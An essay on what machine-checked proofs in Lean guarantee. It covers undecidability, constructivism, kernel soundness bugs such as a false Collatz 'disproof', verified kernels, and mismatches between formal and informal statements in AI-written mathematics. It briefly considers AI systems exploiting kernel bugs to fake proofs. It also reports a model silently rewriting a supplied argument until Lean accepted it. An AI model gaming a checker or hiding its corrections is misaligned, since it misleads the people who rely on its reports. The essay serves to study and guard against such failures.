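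Goldbach's conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of it. The weaker version is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this result. The result doesn't imply Goldbach's conjecture, because it also allows numbers such as 8 and 12, which have three prime factors each but aren't prime. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved the weaker version only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof covers every even number above 2 without that assumption.

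### Questions that no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. This question became known as the halting problem.

Suppose a program $H$ could take the text of any program $p$ and any input $x$, and always correctly output whether $p$ stops on $x$. We could then write a program $D$ that takes a program text $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ stops on its own text. If $H$ outputs "stops", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops.

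Now we run $D$ on its own text. If $D$ stops, $H$ must have output "runs forever", and if $D$ runs forever, $H$ must have output "stops". $H$ is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what we assumed $H$ does.

If there were a program $H$ that could tell whether any given program ever stops, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture, because we could run it on a program that searches for an exception. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that Goldbach's conjecture, or any other particular question, can't be settled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled whether each Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with five states and two symbols stops when started on a blank tape. Each one either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops.

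The proof also limits what programs can check about other programs. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no general test can determine whether a model's code computes the right function, even if that function has an exact specification. Programmers can still prove that particular programs are correct.

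### What a set of axioms leaves unproved

Since searching isn't enough, mathematicians state axioms and look for proofs. In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of this method. Let $T$ be a set of axioms that a program can list, and suppose $T$ is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it.

**First theorem.** If $T$ contains a certain small amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, there is a sentence about whole numbers that $T$ can neither prove nor disprove.

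**Second theorem.** If $T$ also contains the usual principle of induction, $T$ can't prove the standard sentence expressing that $T$ is consistent.

The first theorem is in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. Gödel's own version needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.

A slightly weaker version of the first theorem follows from Turing's result. Suppose $T$ proves only true statements and settles every question about whether a program stops. Then we could decide the halting problem by going through the proofs in $T$ one by one until we found a proof that the program stops or that it doesn't. Since no algorithm can decide the halting problem, $T$ must leave some of these questions open. If a program does stop, $T$ can prove it by listing the steps. So some program never stops, but $T$ can't prove that it doesn't.

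In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a Turing machine with 745 states that stops only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove that it does.

A statement is unprovable only relative to particular axioms. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers, which can grow enormously at first, always come back down to zero. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that this can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Goodstein's proof uses infinite numbers, which aren't part of Peano arithmetic. A program could in principle confirm any single case by running the sequence, but for the sequence that starts at 4, the number of steps has over 100 million digits.

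These theorems apply to any system that works from a fixed list of axioms, whether a person or an AI searches for the proofs. They seldom get in the way of ordinary mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been open for 167 years and turned out to have a proof.

### Whether a proof makes a claim true

Realists about mathematics think a computation only shows us something that was already true. Constructivists tie truth more closely to proof. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that mathematics consists of mental constructions, so a mathematical truth must be one that someone has experienced.

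Michael Dummett gave a different argument in *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (1975). We learn what a sentence means from how people use it, so anyone who understands a sentence must be able to show that understanding in how they use it. People can show that they know what would count as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but according to Dummett, nothing they do could show that they know what it would be for the conjecture to be true without anyone ever being able to recognise that it was. He concluded that the truth of a mathematical statement has to consist in our being able to prove it.

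Per Martin-Löf turned constructivism into a programming language. *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming* (1982) treats a proposition as a kind of specification and a proof of it as a program that meets the specification. A proof that every number has some property is a program that takes any number and returns a proof for that number. A proof of "A or B" must contain a proof of A or a proof of B, along with a label identifying which.

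Some ordinary proofs fail this test. To prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, consider $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$. If it is rational, we are done. If it isn't, raise it to the power $\sqrt2$ and the result is $\sqrt2^{\,2} = 2$, which is rational. The argument doesn't tell us which of the two cases holds, so it can't be a program that outputs an example. It relies on the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Constructivists don't accept this as a general law. (A harder theorem shows that $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is irrational.)

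A realist thinks that Goldbach's conjecture either has an exception among the even numbers or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out. A constructivist won't assert even this without a proof, a refutation or a method guaranteed to produce one or the other.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that truth goes beyond each particular set of axioms, but not that it goes beyond everything people could prove. If the axioms $T$ are consistent, the sentence Gödel constructed is true although $T$ can't prove it. Realists, including Gödel himself, often use this to argue that truth goes beyond proof. But constructivists don't identify truth with proof from one fixed list of axioms. Anyone with good grounds for accepting the sentence has an argument for it that starts from the consistency of $T$, and a constructivist can count that argument as a proof outside $T$ if it meets constructive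 standards.

A better argument for realism is that it seems absurd to say 2,147,483,649 became divisible by 3 only when someone first did the division. Brouwer's view comes close to implying this. Dummett and Martin-Löf can avoid it by requiring only that a proof be available in principle. Trial division would have produced one at any time, so they can agree that the number was already composite. A realist may then ask what made it true, before anyone did the division, that doing it would reveal a factor. The natural answer is that 3 divides the number, which is the realist's original claim.

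Realists have their own difficulty, which Paul Benacerraf set out in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). If numbers exist outside space and time and have no effect on us, it is hard to see how we know anything about them. Constructivists can explain this knowledge more easily, since people can write proofs and run programs.

For decidable claims, the choice between these views hardly matters in practice, because both sides accept the program's answer. The choice matters more for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Verification files published by Andrew Sutherland (2026) show that the proof depends on three standard axioms of Lean. One of them, an axiom of choice, implies the law of excluded middle in Lean, so a strict constructivist can't accept the proof as it stands. A constructive version may well exist. In 1933, Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed how to convert a classical proof in Peano arithmetic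 into a constructive one if the statement proved has the form "every $n$ passes this test" and a program can carry out the test. Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form. Similar conversions exist for stronger systems, but the converted proof may still use assumptions about sets that some constructivists reject.

### Claims about the world

A calculation about the world usually starts from something that people have measured or reported. Suppose a child with a fever weighs 20 kg, the recommended dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. The amount to give is

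$$\frac{20 \text{ kg} \times 15 \text{ mg/kg}}{24 \text{ mg/ml}} = 12.5 \text{ ml}$$

A program can settle that this is the right result for these inputs. But the 20 kg comes from scales, and the 24 mg/ml comes from the manufacturer's label. The recommended dose comes from trials and reports of liver damage at higher doses, which a committee had to weigh up. Perhaps only the parent knows whether the child has already had paracetamol today.

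If someone weighs the child in pounds and enters 44, the same program returns 27.5 ml, more than twice the intended dose, even though its arithmetic is correct. A better program could warn that 44 kg is a lot for a five-year-old, but it couldn't calculate the child's actual weight. It could get the weight from the hospital's records through a tool of the kind that Sethi and colleagues tested, but the tool would return what a nurse had typed in.

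The same data may also allow more than one reasonable calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe their reference estimates as a fixed convention for scoring models, not as the only defensible analysis. With real economics papers, it was hard to agree even on whether an effect was positive or negative. A blinded check of 30 papers, with extra weight on the difficult ones, found only weak agreement with the labels that four language models had supplied (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

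A computation can settle what a forecasting model predicts. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, another computer can run the model on the same readings and confirm that it gives 70%. Only observation can settle whether it rains, and showing whether the model is calibrated takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

Whether to give a mildly feverish child paracetamol depends partly on how much a more comfortable night matters compared with a small risk of side effects. Once someone assigns a number to each, a program can calculate which option scores higher, but it can't show that the numbers are right. It can sometimes show that a person's judgements are inconsistent. If a doctor ranks treatment A above B, B above C and C above A, a program can find the cycle, but the doctor has to decide which ranking to give up.

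## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Checking a finished proof is far more mechanical than finding one. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. According to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

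### A theorem in two lines

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem three_divides : (3 : Nat) ∣ 2147483649 :=
  ⟨715827883, rfl⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that 3 divides 2,147,483,649. `Nat` is Lean's name for the whole numbers from 0 up. In Lean, "$a$ divides $b$" means that $b = a \times c$ for some number $c$, so a proof has to supply $c$ and show that the equation holds. The second line supplies 715,827,883. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is the proof that a thing equals itself, and it works here because both sides of the equation compute to the same number. If the second line supplied 715,827,884 instead, the product would be 2,147,483,652 and Lean would report an error.

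Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, an idea close to Martin-Löf's. Suppose $f$ is a proof that A implies B, and $a$ is a proof of A. Then $f$ is a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, so $f(a)$ is a proof of B. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that $f$ takes objects of type A and that $a$ is one.

Lean's kernel checks proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, the central step is to work out the type of each theorem's proof and compare it with the statement that the author claims to have proved. If the two don't match, the kernel rejects the theorem.

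Proofs may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier theorems. The list is empty for `three_divides`.

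Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and accepts the theorem with a warning. Someone could state Goldbach's conjecture, give `sorry` as the proof, and then use it to prove a second theorem, that $10^{30}$ is the sum of two primes. As the Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor would show the same blue check marks for the second theorem as for a fully proved one, because the second theorem's own proof is complete. Only the second theorem's list of axioms would reveal the missing proof, by including `sorryAx`.

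### Why the author doesn't matter

Most people write long proofs using tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble it, rather than in the raw form that the kernel reads. A tactic can be very complicated and full of bugs, but whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel's check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who calls this design the "de Bruijn criterion". To believe a proof, we can ignore how it was found and rely on the kernel, a fairly small program, to check the result.

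A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. If a sound checker accepts a language model's proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model wrote a step because similar steps are common in textbooks or got it right by luck.

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints parts of their reasoning, including many mistakes. On the last evening, after another agent had objected, one agent realised that it had approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a map from an equation on the side where cancelling isn't valid. If nobody had noticed, the team might have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but a sound kernel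 wouldn't have accepted a proof of it.

### What still has to be right

A checked proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that several other things are in order. (Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant is a separate matter.)

The logic itself has to be consistent, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Thomas Hales has more reason than most to care about this, having led a project of about 20 work-years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. He had announced the proof in 1998, and after years of work the referees would only say that they were 99% certain of it.

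Hales writes that he values mathematics most for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". He thinks a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner gives mathematicians who are used to set theory "some reassurance" about Lean's foundations. Werner showed how to translate ZFC set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with some extra assumptions about very large sets. So someone who trusts that somewhat stronger set theory has little reason to worry about the type theory. Some such trust is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

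Werner's result concerns the logic on paper, but a kernel is software. Lean's logic defines a whole number as either 0 or the successor of another whole number, so 2,147,483,649 is the result of applying the successor operation to 0 more than two billion times. Instead of counting that far, the kernel uses an ordinary arithmetic routine, which has to give the same answers as the definition. The compiler that translated the kernel into machine code could have introduced an error. The operating system or the hardware could also cause errors, and a list by Mario Carneiro, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces, includes magnets on the hard drive and cosmic rays.

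Hardware faults are the least worrying problem, because repeating the check on other machines will expose almost all of them. A bug in the kernel's code is worse, because every copy of the kernel has it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

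Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. The disproof had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture, and Kumar could have used the same trick to "prove" the conjecture instead.

De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that was not used to build its members, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A user could supply an expression that breaks Lean's rules and then derive `False`.

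Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because the front end, which translates what users type, checks those expressions before the kernel gets them. Kumar's proof used metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions straight to the kernel.

The other kernel, nanoda, did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug in how it handled extracting a component from a structure, such as the first number from a pair. The skipped expression exploited this second bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported it, and a fix was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

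The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory, and concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He is right, but two kernels protect much less against someone looking for bugs than against honest mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a thousand faulty proofs, independently of the other. Then only one in a million honest but faulty proofs would get past both. But an author who knows a bug in each kernel can write a proof that gets past both every time.

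The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released three days before Kumar's disproof, credit Patrick Hulin with finding a different kernel bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs. De Moura says nanoda caught all of those.

It is reasonable to worry that an AI would exploit such a bug to avoid the work of a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to. Even so, *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones.

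### Whether too much sits in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design left it open to this trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that a proof assistant should assume very little and derive the rest. He borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulating what we want to "theft" and deriving it to "honest toil". In set theory or simple type theory, one can start from a few principles, construct inductive types and recursive functions, and prove that they behave as they should. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks it like any other mathematics. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, so a mistake there can make it accept a proof of anything.

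The record after July partly supports Paulson. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list at least five kernel bugs that could have led to false theorems. Two, including the Collatz bug, were in the handling of nested types, and others were elsewhere, for example in how the kernel handles variables. Breitner thinks the theory of nested types was always plausible, but concedes that the implementation involves "hairy bookkeeping". He has since written a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones and proves that they follow the right rules, which is the kind of work Paulson wants.

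Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. Robin Milner found a way to avoid this in Edinburgh in the 1970s. He made "theorem" a protected data type that only the rules of inference can create. Any theorem the program holds must therefore have come from valid steps, so nobody needs to keep a record of them. Paulson compares Lean's stored proofs to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and then also fails to start. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

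Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that nanoda caught the bugs Selsam had found, which partly answers Paulson. But those bugs turned up in a deliberate search, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that people already believed.

Anyone can also write a new checker and run it on a stored proof without running the author's code. This advantage matters more for proofs by AI. Paulson advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. Lean's developers kept their larger kernel and the stored proofs but, as with Candle, opted for a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

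### A kernel with a consistency proof

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean itself, which made it possible to state and prove theorems about the kernel's own code. It ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But in July 2026 the proof of its correctness didn't yet cover inductive types. Carneiro had copied the code for those from the official kernel, so the second kernel had the Collatz bug too. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

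Breitner looked for a quicker way and, on 30 July, asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step with a proof in a small system of set theory. The modified version handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Breitner dropped it and later made a kernel with Claude, con-leche, which has a single proof that covers everything it could accept.

Lean has shipped with the con-leche kernel since October. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would correspond to a member of the empty set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche cannot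 accept such a proof.

This rules out every mistake of the kind the Collatz disproof relied on, without slowing down checking. On Mathlib, con-leche needs about 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

A machine-checked proof still requires some trust. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so if that kernel has another bug, the proof might depend on it. An honest attempt at a proof is unlikely to run into such a bug without anyone noticing, and other kernels can check the same proof. Having con-leche check it adds only limited assurance, because a broken checker might well accept a broken proof of its own correctness. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Con-leche offers no evidence for that assumption, but anyone who doubts it would also have to doubt much of ordinary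 mathematics.

The compiler could also introduce errors, because the proof is about con-leche's source code in Lean and what runs is a compiled program. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and then proved, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels go through different compilers and use different libraries for large numbers, so the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both.

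The command `lake check --paranoid` now exports a proof and runs it through all the kernels that come with Lean: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, since continuing could give a wrong answer.

### Four questions about a proof that nobody has read

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, especially if an AI wrote the code:

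1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The first needs a reader who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code. Computers can mostly handle the other three, and the Fermat and Riemann proofs are the largest tests so far of whether they can do so at scale.

Compiling means that Lean processes every file, builds the proofs and passes them to the kernel. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, advise making sure that the file with the main theorem is part of the build, since otherwise the build can succeed without checking the theorem.

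The Fermat proof took Claude 11 days and is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture had produced about 500,000 lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, he put it in a sandbox, because unknown code can delete files, for example, while it compiles. His machine very quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. A clean build takes nearly six hours on a machine of that size.

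The agents had worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming the statements its proof depended on. This let many agents work in parallel, but two theorems that relied on each other could both pass without either being proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent therefore told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, and a day later it built them as a single project.

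That build was set to fail unless the final theorem depended on exactly the three standard axioms, with no `sorry` anywhere. This check addresses Buzzard's third question, because code can compile even when its proof of the main theorem relies on an extra assumption.

A fake proof from September shows how an extra assumption can get into a proof. Lean can let a compiled program do a calculation and accept the result as an axiom, which is faster than having the kernel do it. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a case where the compiled program disagreed with Lean's logic. When the calculation was to extract one byte from an extremely distant position in a piece of text, the result was an empty text in Lean's logic but the whole text in the compiled program. Ilunga combined the two results into a false proof that an empty text equals a non-empty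 one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in a few lines. The editor showed the usual check marks. This wasn't a bug in the kernel, and `#print axioms` revealed the extra assumption by listing a fourth entry for the compiled calculation.

For proofs from an untrusted author, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a short file containing only the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The tool then checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement, with the same definitions and no forbidden axioms, and runs one or more kernels on the result. It builds the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, so the author's code can't interfere with the final check. But comparator can't make up for a faulty kernel. According to the notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Collatz bug got past comparator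 when it used only the official kernel.

So we need other kernels to answer the fourth question. For the Fermat proof, comparator ran the official kernel, and Anthropic also ran nanoda, with small patches to speed it up. Both kernels accepted the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis got a much more thorough check. Alpöge released it on 20 November, and Sutherland had most of the results by that evening. All 175,187 files compiled without an error. The exported proof was nearly 62 gigabytes, which nanoda accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The lean4lean kernel also accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise its default limit on calculation steps for five of them.

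The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check the proof because it used a kind of inductive type they didn't yet support. A newer version of con-leche did. Declining is a harmless way for a checker to fail, since it leaves the question open instead of giving a wrong answer.

By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people had all accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines and got the same export file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Unless the underlying set theory is flawed, the proof can be wrong only if all these checkers failed on the same file, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Hardly any theorem in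 modern mathematics has been checked this strictly.

Maintaining such large proofs is harder than checking them once. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels won't scale that far. At the Riemann proof's ratio of data to code, a billion lines would produce an export file of about 3.6 terabytes. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

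## Whether the formal statement says what the sentence says

A kernel never receives the English sentence that a formal statement should express, so someone has to compare the two. A formal statement is a faithful translation of a sentence if both express the same claim about the same objects under the same conditions.

A sentence and its formal translation can both be true and still mean different things. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine an AI that has to translate "There are infinitely many odd numbers" but misreads "odd" as "prime". Lean would accept a proof of the mistranslated statement, because there are infinitely many primes, but that is a different theorem. All autoformalisation, the translation by AI of ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs, carries this risk.

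### The theorem, the printed proof and the rest of the paper

A reader might think the Lean code that comes with a mathematics paper confirms the theorem, the printed proof, or everything the paper claims. The code can confirm the theorem even if the Lean proof differs from the printed one, as long as the formal version of the theorem is faithful. It confirms the printed proof only if the Lean proof follows the same argument, and it confirms everything in the paper only if it states every lemma faithfully and proves it.

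Bastounis and colleagues show how a correct Lean proof can hide a wrong printed one. Their theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At $x = 0$, $p(x)$ is 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1, and $x - 1$ is negative whenever $x$ is below 1. They asked the model to write this argument as Lean code that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and wrote a valid proof. So Lean confirmed a true theorem, but the argument the model had received was still wrong.

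In another test, the model replaced the supplied argument with a slightly different one, even though the original was correct. This isn't surprising if the model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, with no other test of success. A repaired proof then counts as a success, and if the original is wrong, only a repaired proof can pass.

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true will welcome the repair. Scientific American reports that a system from the company Math, Inc. turned a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the paper. It also reports that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. But unless a system lists its corrections, the author won't find out that the printed proof needed any.

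### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

A mistake in the theorem's own translation is more serious, because the Lean code then doesn't confirm even the theorem. In the Xena Project post that sets out the four questions about Lean proofs, Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

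Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. It would be right in a textbook whose natural numbers start at 1. Requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive fixes it.

The false version compiles because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed. But nobody could prove it with a sound kernel, so someone would discover the mistake as soon as they tried. A program that tested small values would find the counterexample on its first attempt.

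Proving a formal statement doesn't expose a mistake that makes it weaker than intended. In an example from a lecture in a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi, the intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version covers only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the statement has no counterexamples and its proof is trivial.

The Lean community guidelines explain that Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. They also warn that someone can redefine the natural numbers, or an operation on them, so that a line reads like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

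The expert may have a lot to read. A finite simple group is, roughly, a finite system of symmetries that doesn't break down into smaller ones. By the classification theorem, each of these groups belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the theorem. According to the Xena Project, the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

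Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code for the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the list, and the formal statement would be false and have no proof. But if the definition of one of the infinite families let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

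Further proofs can catch some of these mistakes without anyone reading all 5,600 lines. For example, the Monster has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements, so one could ask for a formal proof that the group in the code has exactly the right number. If the group had any other number of elements, the definition would be wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

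The Xena Project estimates that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal versions were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive result in itself, but a reader who saw that the code compiled could easily think Lean had checked the conjecture. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same of the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis.

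Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't done these checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that people were calling the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could verify the solutions.

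OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A kernel would reject a proof with a sign error, so the pattern is encouraging, but three cases are very weak evidence. If withdrawals were unrelated to Lean code, three manuscripts picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time ($0.55^3$). The three withdrawals also seem to come from the same mistake, so they are closer to one case than to three. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

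### Four derivatives or five

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof, with Lean code, that their solutions can break down. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page accompanying the code, lists the main theorems. One is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. A similar theorem covers flows that repeat in space. OpenAI says that these are two of the alternatives in the official description of the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize.

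A formal statement may translate the official wording faithfully and still not express the question people wanted answered. The official wording allows an outside force on the fluid, but many mathematicians cared more about the case without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can't settle the dispute over which question the prize was for.

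Bastounis and colleagues looked instead at the steps in between and found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. One lemma concerns a smooth function $F$ of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each. It asks for a function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is $F$. Write $N^{-1}F$ for that function, and $\|G\|_m$ for the largest absolute value that a function $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches. The paper claims

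$$\|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4}$$

but the closest theorem in the Lean code has $m+5$ on the right. The Lean version is weaker, because to control the same number of derivatives of the solution, it needs bounds on one more derivative of $F$.

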